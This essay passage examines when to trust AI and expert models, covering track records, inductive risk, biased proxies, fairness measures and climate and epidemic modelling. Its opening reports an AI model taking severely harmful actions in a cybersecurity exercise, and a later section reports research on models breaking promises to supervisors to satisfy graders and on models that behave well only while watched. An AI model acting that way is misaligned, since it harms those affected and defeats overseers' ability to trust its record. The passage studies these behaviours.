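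Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Afterwards, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no other incident as bad. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. But the rate was this low mainly because the situation rarely came up. When Anthropic recreated such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time.

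Two newer models took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the recreated exercise really was a simulation. The models in the incidents also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

### Outcomes that nobody learns

A bank that follows an AI's advice on loans learns which borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The AI could wrongly advise rejecting thousands of good applicants, and none of those mistakes would appear in its record.

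In security, a good outcome may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet. HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then reported that Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The attack breaks a small version of HAWK in about 2³⁸ steps, 67 million times fewer than the roughly 2⁶⁴ that cryptographers had expected.

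Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, but it would need keys twice as large to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. According to The Hacker News (2026), its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic announced it.

The flaw had been there throughout the review. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they didn't know whether anyone could. Two years of review had shown only that the experts who looked hadn't found an attack, which was weak evidence that an attacker with different abilities would also fail. The review still served its purpose, since nobody was using HAWK yet.

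Nobody had to trust Claude's track record to accept this result, because people can run the attack and see that it works. Another of the model's discoveries, a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, was harder to confirm because it is still far too slow to carry out. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A good track record would be especially valuable in cases like this, where checking an answer takes longer than finding it.

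### Errors that come together

A thousand successes are weaker evidence if they aren't independent. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from 20 hospitals, 50 from each, and cases from the same hospital tend to go right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 10.8 (1 + 49 × 0.2). The record is equivalent to about 93 independent cases, and the limit on the error rate rises from 0.3% to roughly 3%.

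Shared errors also do more damage at once. One bad monsoon forecast from India's agriculture ministry could lead many farmers to sow at the wrong time. Farmers who rely on their own judgment may make more mistakes overall, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake in the same year.

### An adviser that behaves differently when it matters

A track record belongs to a particular version of an AI. After a developer retrains the model, it may behave differently under the same name.

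An AI may also have earned its record by doing whatever would score well. Developers often train models with an automated grader that rewards good answers. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model will have the same record as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other's described a grader that rewards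 honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on its estimate of what the grader wanted. The researchers also trained models to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

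The late version is not the o3 that OpenAI released. The main measurements cover only coding tasks, and the trend was stronger on some than on others. Still, the experiment shows that more training toward high scores can make a model more inclined to follow its grader over its developers when the two conflict. A good record under supervision would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is grading it, or when the grader can't tell good answers from bad ones.

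### Questions without an answer key

The hardest case is an adviser that is better than every available judge on a question whose answer nobody will ever learn. For example, an AI might have predicted wars, recessions and elections better than any expert for ten years. A charitable foundation asks it what to try to achieve over the next fifty years, and the trustees find its answer strange. The AI's record includes no case where it recommended an aim and somebody later found out whether that aim was right.

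The trustees still have some reason to listen. A good forecaster notices things that others overlook and can keep track of complicated arguments, which also helps in choosing aims. People take advice about how to live from friends who have shown good judgment in other matters. But a friend has much the same needs as they do, and an AI may not, so it could forecast very well and still recommend bad aims. Since advice about aims can't be checked against known correct answers, developers can train an AI to give it only by rewarding answers that people or other AIs approve of.

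Zagzebski suggests another standard, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her, I am justified in believing an authority if I judge that doing so is more likely than working it out myself to give me a belief that survives my conscientious reflection. The trustees could adopt the AI's aim for a year and see whether they still agree with it. But the AI would probably have supplied many of the arguments they reflected on, and a sufficiently persuasive AI could make them keep agreeing with bad advice.

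Keren argues that to be justified in believing an authority, a person needs grounds for thinking that the authority has good reasons for its beliefs, not just that it is more reliable than they are. A student who knows nothing about a subject isn't justified in believing a classmate who is only slightly less ignorant. A chess engine's record can provide such grounds, but the trustees have no such record of the AI's advice about aims, so they have to look at the AI's reasons. They no longer need to defer if they understand the reasons and find them convincing, but if they can't understand them, they may reject excellent advice without ever learning that it was excellent.

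The trustees can at least make the problem smaller. The AI's recommendation probably depends partly on predictions, such as how many lives a vaccination program would save in five years. Such predictions can be checked against what happens, so the AI's record is relevant to them. The trustees would still have to decide how much saving those lives matters compared with the other things they could do.

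### When to defer and how far

Lange proposes that people should normally defer to an AI with a proven record in its field, but hold back in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself.
- There are signs of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider.

Lange fears that without such exceptions, people will assume a successful AI has already taken their own reasons into account. Lange thinks few current systems have earned even this much deference, though some narrow medical-imaging tools come close.

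Lange presents this as an alternative to preemption, but the two give the same advice whenever no exception applies. The exception for new evidence is also easy to misuse. In the standard example, which the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in 1954, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, and an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But people often think they have evidence like this when they don't. An organization can find out whether its staff are good at judging when to overrule the AI by recording each time they do so and who turned out to be right.

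Lange also expects people to keep their skills, because they must stay alert for exceptions. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason for doubt, since its doctors got worse at finding growths unaided even though they remained in charge of the procedure.

Separate records for each kind of case make it easier to see when to withhold trust. If an AI handles 9,900 routine cases and 100 unusual ones, and gets 50 of each wrong, it is right 99% of the time overall but only half the time on the unusual cases. Durán and Formanek likewise warn against taking a method that has succeeded in one field and using it in a completely different one. A useful record would also note which version of the AI gave the advice and in how many cases nobody learned the outcome.

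A second adviser helps most when it works differently from the first. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model predicted that it would affect 5–10% more of the population, because it left out most details of who meets whom. People therefore had more reason to trust the predicted timing than the predicted size. Two language models are a less useful pair because they share many errors.

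When nobody can tell how reliable an adviser is, people can still limit the harm from a mistake by acting in small steps. The foundation could spend 2% of its money on the AI's strange aim and set a date to review the results. Small steps also add to the adviser's record, as Utah's acne pilot does. They give less protection when the harm appears late, as it did with the hormone DES. Nor can they expose an AI that behaves well only while people are watching, since its first twenty steps would look like those of a trustworthy one. Before committing the rest of its money, the foundation would need some reason to trust the AI besides the success of the earlier steps.

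## Value judgments inside technical answers

Suppose a doctor asks an AI whether a patient needs antibiotics, and it recommends them. The recommendation depends on medical facts and on a value judgment about how bad it would be to leave an infection untreated, compared with giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. A good track record can't show whether that judgment is right, because two AIs could estimate every patient's risk equally well and still recommend different treatments if they weigh these harms differently.

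Philosophers have argued about such judgments since at least the 1940s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they didn't insist on being surer.

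Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner argues that nobody can decide how much of this risk to take without judging how bad each mistake would be.

### Setting a threshold

A little algebra shows how this judgment affects a medical decision. Suppose treatment brings a benefit *B* to a patient who is ill and does harm *H* to one who is well. If the probability of illness is *p*, treatment does more good than harm on average when:

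*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

This is the same as:

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Say a patient has a 30% chance of being ill. If the benefit of treating an ill patient is nine times as large as the harm of treating a well one, the threshold for treatment is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, and the doctor should treat. If the benefit and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the doctor should not treat, even though the medical facts are the same. Of 100 such patients, 30 are ill and 70 are well. Treating them all gains 270 units and loses 70 in the first case, but gains 30 and loses 70 in the second.

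The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the value judgment behind a cutoff. A doctor who treats only when the risk is above 50% is in effect judging a missed illness to be no worse than a needless treatment. Many classification programs use a 50% cutoff by default, so a hospital that never changes the setting has accepted that judgment, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### Whether experts can report only probabilities

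In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both well.

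The Indian monsoon forecasts worked much as Jeffrey recommended, since they left each farmer to decide how much risk to take. Jeffrey admitted that his proposal would be hard to carry out in science generally, because textbooks list the laws of physics without their probabilities. An AI that answers one question at a time can more easily attach a probability to each answer.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. In practice somebody has to write down a number, and an adviser who summarizes messy evidence as "about 30%" has already decided which doubts are small enough to leave out. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor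 makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly on the grounds that public decisions differ from private ones.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives what is probably the best answer to Jeffrey. Scientists risk harmful mistakes long before they have a probability to report, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, to see whether it caused cancer. Different pathologists later re-examined the same slides of the rats' livers. Among the 50 female rats on the middle dose, Douglas reports, they counted these numbers with tumors:

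| Year | Who commissioned or did the reading | Rats with tumors |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Dow Chemical | 20 |
| 1980 | US Environmental Protection Agency | 27 |
| 1990 | Paper industry | 9 |

Pathologists had adopted new categories for liver damage by 1990, so the counts don't prove that anyone favored a client. Even with these categories, the seven pathologists in the last group had to settle disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist risks needlessly strict regulation by counting borderline growths as tumors and harm to the public by ignoring them. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have fully solved the problem, because the higher doses damaged the liver in ways a pathologist could see.

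Interpreting the results involved another choice. Rats on the lowest dose showed no significant increase in tumors. That dose might have been harmless, or the study might have been too small to detect the harm. If the dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the 50 rats was affected. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

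Douglas thinks that values cannot replace evidence, and that they matter only when scientists are uncertain and can foresee that a mistake would affect people. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, also argue that research involves some tradeoffs that no formal method can resolve. Jeffrey's proposal usefully lets patients and officials set the final threshold themselves, but an official who receives only a probability of cancer can't tell how much it depends on the borderline slides.

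### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Climate economists have to choose how heavily to discount harms to future generations, and AI developers make similar value judgments when they decide what a system should predict and which data to use. The choice of a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, can matter more than anything inside the model.

Many American health systems give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs, and use algorithms to find these patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such widely used algorithm, using records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients there with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra help.

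The algorithm used a patient's future medical costs as a proxy for health needs. It did not use race, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker. At the cutoff for automatic entry, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they face more barriers to getting care and have reasons to trust doctors less. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted their costs accurately.

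Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The share rose to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new algorithms in the same way but with different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each one ranked highest:

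| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own target, and all three did reasonably well on the others, so the hospital could not have chosen between them by testing their accuracy. It first had to decide what the program was for. Predicting cost makes some sense if the aim is to save money, which was part of the program's purpose. A hospital should predict illness if it wants to help the sickest people, but if it wants to do the most good, it would have to predict who will benefit most from extra care. That is harder, and those patients may not be the sickest.

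Doctors had a chance to correct the algorithm, because the hospital also asked them to consider patients with somewhat lower scores, but this made little difference. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Changing what the algorithm predicted worked much better. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried predicting a combination of health and cost, the extra illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84%.

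### Fairness measures that conflict

The cost algorithm was fair by one measure, since a given score meant the same cost for both groups. People can disagree about which measure of fairness to use even when they agree on what a system should predict.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Other researchers replied, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

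Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. They considered three conditions:

- Of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, about 30% are later rearrested.
- People who will be rearrested receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not be rearrested also receive the same average score in both groups.

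All three can hold at once only if the tool predicts perfectly or both groups have the same *base rate*, which is the share of people who will be rearrested. The proof also applies to human judges who estimate risks.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula for a tool that simply flags some people as high-risk. If *p* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flags that are correct and *m* is the share of future rearrests that the tool misses, then the share of other people it wrongly flags is:

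*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people have rearrest rates of 50% and 20%. In both, 80% of the tool's flags are correct, and it misses 20% of the people who will be rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of the others wrongly flagged | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

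The tool wrongly flags 20% of the people in group A who will not be rearrested, but only 5% of such people in group B. The developers could remove this difference by raising group B's rate to 20%, which would mean wrongly flagging 160 people, but then only half of the flags in group B would be correct. Or they could lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, but the tool would then flag only 100 of the 500 people in group A who will be rearrested.

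Further work on the model's design would not settle which of these is fairest. A judge may want a flag to indicate the same risk for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about wrong flags. More accurate predictions would reduce the conflict, and choosing a better outcome to predict might too. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, but police watch some groups more closely than others, so arrests are an imperfect proxy for crime.

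### Default values in chatbot advice

A chatbot's advice also affects which options people consider. Someone who asks whether drugs or surgery would be better for a bad knee may never hear about physiotherapy. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that in busy workplaces a human supervisor may end up approving whatever the AI recommends, after the AI has also supplied and framed the alternatives. Wording matters too. In the experiment with mental health calls, the biased model swayed people only when it told them what to do.

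Language models also seem to have consistent leanings. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked three models from different companies to choose between two options in each of 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and other personal matters. For instance, one person was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. The researchers had used GPT-4o to identify the main value behind each option, and people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of its labels. All three models favored exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection.

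This doesn't show that the advice was bad, because growth may have been the better choice in many of these cases. But if millions of people consult models with similar leanings, the advice will push them in the same direction, whereas friends and relatives would have given more varied advice. These were also older models that had to choose without giving an explanation, and people usually have longer conversations with a chatbot.

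In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes discussing a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The others read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations. Afterwards, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests, such as success, relative to social ones. Compared with the readers, they had shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot.

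The effect had almost vanished by the next task, so there is no sign that the chatbots lastingly changed anyone's values. A temporary shift could still matter to someone who makes a big decision right after a chat. People's ratings of the chatbot did not predict how much their priorities shifted, so a user's impression of it may be a poor guide to its influence. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks.

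### What a decision-maker has to understand

To question the health algorithm, a hospital manager needed to understand its result, not how it combined thousands of insurance records. She had to know that it predicted cost, and know enough about health care to suspect that some sick people cost little.

But knowing the target was not enough. Predicting cost was standard across the industry, and the people who built and evaluated these algorithms knew it, but they lacked a comparison with another reasonable target. A manager who doesn't understand the model can still ask the developer to rank the same patients by illness, then check who moves up or down the list.

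Decision-makers can also save effort by finding out which value judgments would change the answer. Suppose one doctor treats patients whose chance of being ill is above 10%, and another treats only above 50%. If a patient has an 80% chance of being ill, both will treat, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement. If the chance is 30%, only the first will treat, so they need to decide whether the benefit to an ill patient is more than about 2.3 times the harm to a well one (70/30 is about 2.3). The doctor and patient can discuss that question without knowing how the AI arrived at 30%.

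Value judgments are harder to find with a chatbot, because they may lie in which points its answers emphasize. It might help users to write down their priorities before the conversation, so they can check later whether those priorities changed and whether the chatbot gave a good reason for the change.

### Disclosure, alternative answers and public values

Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make. Developers could do the same by publishing a system's target, its proxy, the weight it gives each kind of error and the groups they compared. This is especially useful when one rule applies to everyone, as with a hospital's cutoff, because people can then argue about the rule. But a complex system involves too many choices to list, as when the pathologists made one for every borderline slide. Developers also can't disclose leanings they haven't measured. Even when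 people are told about a bias, they may not act on the information. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which a biased AI influenced the opinions of people who wrote with its help, despite warnings.

Another approach is to show how the answer changes under different values. An AI could tell the doctor that treatment is better if she thinks the benefit is more than 2.3 times the harm, and that otherwise she should wait. This seems the best option for a decision that mainly affects one person, and it keeps most of the appeal of Jeffrey's proposal. But six choices with two settings each already produce 64 combinations, and choosing which few to display is also a value judgment. Offering several answers does not guarantee neutrality either, since the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment shifted people's priorities without recommending anything.

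Some researchers would rather fit a single answer to the user. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes tests in which the AI had to recommend one side clearly, even when the tradeoffs were close, and could not mention value labels. Such an answer may suit the user's values well, but she can't easily check whether the AI has understood them.

Developers could also train a model on values gathered from the public. That would be less arbitrary than letting a few companies set its defaults, and it would help when nobody has time to examine the choices behind a quick piece of advice. But members of the public disagree with one another. If half want treatment recommended above a 10% risk and half above a 50% risk, an AI that uses the average of 30% will advise against treatment at a 20% risk, when the first half would want it, and recommend treatment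 at a 40% risk, when the second half would refuse it.

Training a model on chosen values can also have side effects. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that this training left models' question answering intact but substantially changed how often they refused unsafe requests. Training on open-mindedness or justice also made models validate users more. If the public voted to make a model open-minded, they could therefore get one that agrees with them too readily.

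## Governing with climate, epidemic and economic models that few understand

Long before chatbots, governments acted on results that few officials could follow. Computer models have helped ministers decide how fast to cut carbon emissions, when to close schools and how much to borrow. These models contain value judgments, as a hospital's algorithm does. Most of them are not AI. People wrote their equations, and a specialist with enough time can read them, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers in a large neural network. But ministers rarely have that time, so governments have had to find other ways to tell good results from bad ones.

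### What damage in a hundred years is worth today

An *integrated assessment model* joins a simplified economy to a simplified climate. Its inputs include population, productivity, the cost of cutting emissions, how much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon dioxide, and how much damage each degree of warming does. At each step the economy produces goods and emissions, the emissions raise the temperature, and the warming destroys some of the goods. Weisbach explains that these steps are repeated over several hundred simulated years. To estimate the *social cost of carbon*, modelers run the model again with one extra ton of emissions and add up the extra damage.

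Much of that damage comes late, so the answer depends heavily on how the modelers compare future money with present money. The standard rule for the yearly discount rate *r* is:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here δ is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

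In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government that set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. With expected growth of 1.3%, that makes *r* 1.4%. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that this rate was far too low. In an article the next year he set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which with growth of 2% makes *r* 5.5%.

Damage *D* that occurs *t* years from now is worth *D* × *e*^(−*rt*) today. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is therefore worth about $247 billion today at Stern's rate and $4 billion at Nordhaus's, a ratio of about 60. The difference in δ accounts for a factor of only about 4, and the differences in η and *g* account for the remaining factor of about 15.

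Stern thought it wrong to count people less because they are born later, and set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With δ at 1.5%, the welfare of someone alive in 100 years counts for 22% as much as ours. Nordhaus replied that the rate has to match the returns people actually earn on investments, since money invested elsewhere might do more for future generations. He added that Stern expected people to be about twelve times richer by 2200, so Stern's policy would have poorer people sacrifice for richer ones. At Stern's rate, preventing a loss of 0.01% of output a year from 2200 onwards would justify spending 15% of a year's world consumption now, which Nordhaus thought absurd.

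### Using a small model to question a large one

Nordhaus wrote that it was "virtually impossible for mortals outside the group" to understand the Stern Review's detailed results. He put the review's assumptions into his own much smaller model, DICE, which treats the world as a single region, rather than take the review's model apart. The version of DICE he used in 2006 had different settings from the one in the 2007 article.

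| DICE settings | δ | η | Best carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's own | 3%, slowly falling | 1 | $17.12 |
| Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| Stern's δ, with η changed to fit market returns | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 |

Lowering δ alone made the carbon price nine times as high. Raising η to match market returns brought the price almost back to its original level, so a low δ leads to drastic policies only when η is low too. An official could learn this from three runs of a small model without examining the large one. But Stern's figure was $311, and Nordhaus couldn't tell why it was still twice as high as the price in his second run, because the two models differ in too many ways.

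Opponents can also rerun a small model with their own assumptions. In *Endogenous Growth, Convexity of Damage and Climate Risk*, Dietz and Stern ran DICE with different assumptions about growth, damage and risk, and found that it supported deep cuts in emissions.

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was skeptical of Stern's discount rate but argued that economists are much less sure of the right rate than they think. This uncertainty matters because using the average of the possible rates understates the expected present value of future damage. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right, a trillion dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $125 billion today on average, which is equivalent to using a rate of 2.1%. Using the midpoint of the two rates would give $32 billion.

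The American government has twice in three years changed the discount rate it uses to convert future costs and benefits into present values. According to the Institute for Policy Integrity's *How Updated Climate Damage Values and Discount Rates Will Affect Regulatory Analysis*, agencies used 3% and 7% from 2003 until the White House lowered the default to 2% in November 2023. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Trump administration then revoked the new guidance and restored the old. With continuous compounding, a trillion dollars a century from now is worth $135 billion today at 2%, $50 billion at 3% and less than $1 billion at 7%.

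People who dislike a model's result can use this sensitivity to argue against the model. Gae and Dayaratna (2025), in *Social Cost of Carbon*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, adjusted the assumptions of a model that the Biden administration had adopted. They got much lower and possibly negative costs, and concluded that the model was too fragile to guide regulation. Testing a model this way is legitimate, and officials should want outsiders to do it. But sensitivity alone doesn't support their conclusion, because a model that produced the same estimate at discount rates of 2% and 7% would be faulty.

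The administration has gone further than changing the rate. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies that the whole calculation has a poor scientific basis and is politicized. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal limits on power plants' carbon emissions that June, its analysis put no money value on the climate damage, as Chemnick (2025) reports in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. Refusing to choose a number still involves a value judgment, because a harm without a price adds nothing to the costs in a cost-benefit analysis and so counts for less than it would at Stern's rate or Nordhaus's.

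### How an epidemic model reached the British government

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on COVID-19. CEBM's *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020), an Oxford appraisal, summarizes the report's most famous prediction, that if nobody did anything, 81% of people would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 apart would cut peak demand for hospital care by two-thirds and halve the deaths. But the team warned that this would still leave about 250,000 dead and overwhelm intensive care, and that only much stricter measures could avoid that. On the day the report was published, the prime minister asked people to stop all non-essential contact, and a week later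 he announced a lockdown.

For two weeks before the government changed its mind, its advisers had been getting results similar to those in Imperial College London's *Report 9*. *Report 9* itself mentions that the modeling had already informed policy. On 2 March the Imperial team produced *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs)*, a table of how much measures such as school closures would help. The government's modeling committee, SPI-M, warned the same day of more than 500,000 deaths, according to the journalists Grey and MacAskill. A week later Steven Riley, also at Imperial, wrote a paper urging the government to stop trying merely to slow the epidemic. Channel 4 News made the paper public in *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020).

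The modelers did not brief ministers. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that he had no discussions with any minister. The team's results went to SPI-M and to SAGE, the main scientific advisory group, where other modelers could challenge them. SAGE considered the team's ninth report as one of four papers behind SPI-M's agreed view.

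Committees like these let a minister rely on specialists who have questioned one another, without having to follow any one model, but they take time. In a statement to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson complained that on 11 February his team had published an estimate of the share of infected people who die, but that SPI-M didn't include such estimates in its agreed statement until after 1 March. The specialists were also not very independent of each other. Grey and MacAskill report that two centers, at Imperial and at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, mostly drove policy, and that their leading modelers had both helped found SPI-M. The Royal Society later set up a scheme to bring in modelers from other fields.

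Officials could have checked the main prediction with a textbook equation. Suppose that people mix evenly, that nobody changes their behavior, and that each infected person at first infects *R* others. The share *z* of the population who eventually catch the disease then satisfies:

*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*Rz*)

The Imperial team estimated *R* at 2.4, which makes *z*, the share of people infected, about 88%. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so if 1% of those infected died, there would be roughly 570,000 deaths. That is close to the Imperial model's 510,000, even though the equation has one input and the model had hundreds. The equation can't be used to decide whether to close schools, but it shows that the danger didn't depend on some obscure detail of the program.

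In the UK COVID-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* (2025), the chair found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of people could catch the virus in a "reasonable worst case", but still failed to appreciate the risk. The label may have made this worse. Planners use it for a bad outcome that they should prepare for but don't expect, and an Imperial College London (2020) paper that SAGE considered on 5 March carries a note that its results are not a forecast. But a virus like this infects about 80% of people if nobody stops it. An official could repeat the number correctly without understanding that it depended on what the government did next. According to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* (2025), the inquiry blamed delay for about 23,000 deaths in the first wave, a figure that also comes from a model.

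### What other people found in the code

The public could not see the program, CovidSim, when the government acted on its results. That March, Ferguson admitted that it consisted of thousands of lines of undocumented code he had written more than 13 years earlier to study influenza. The team and outside programmers cleaned up the code and released it that spring, and software engineers criticized it harshly.

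Their most serious complaint was that the program could give different results from identical inputs. Some variation is normal, since a simulated epidemic depends on chance, and modelers average many runs. But each run begins with a number, the *seed*, that determines every chance event in it, so two runs with the same seed should match exactly. If they don't, a programmer who changes the code can't easily tell whether a different result comes from a new mistake.

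In June 2020 Stephen Eglen, a researcher at Cambridge, reran the tidied code and got numbers mostly within 5% of those in the report. Another team reproduced the report's results exactly with the original program, but only on one cloud computing service. These reruns showed that the messy code had not produced the alarming figures by accident, but they could not show that the model described the epidemic correctly.

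The second team, which included Peter Coveney of University College London, also tested how much the model's predictions depended on its 940 inputs, as Medical Xpress' *Multiple simulations best for COVID-19 predictions* (2020) reports. The researchers narrowed the inputs to 60 with help from the Imperial team, and then to the 19 that mattered most. They varied all 19 at once within plausible limits, in 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

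The published report had predicted 8,700 deaths under the stricter scenario. The average across the new runs was almost twice that, and some runs gave five or six times as many. The spread in the predictions, relative to their average, was three times the spread in the inputs. Three inputs explained between half and two-thirds of the variation: how long people take to become infectious, how well social distancing works, and how quickly sick people start to isolate.

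A sensitivity analysis probably helps officials most by identifying the few inputs that most affect a model's results. Ministers cannot discuss 940 inputs in a cabinet meeting, but they can ask how sure anyone is that people will keep their distance, and they may know more about how people will behave than the modelers do.

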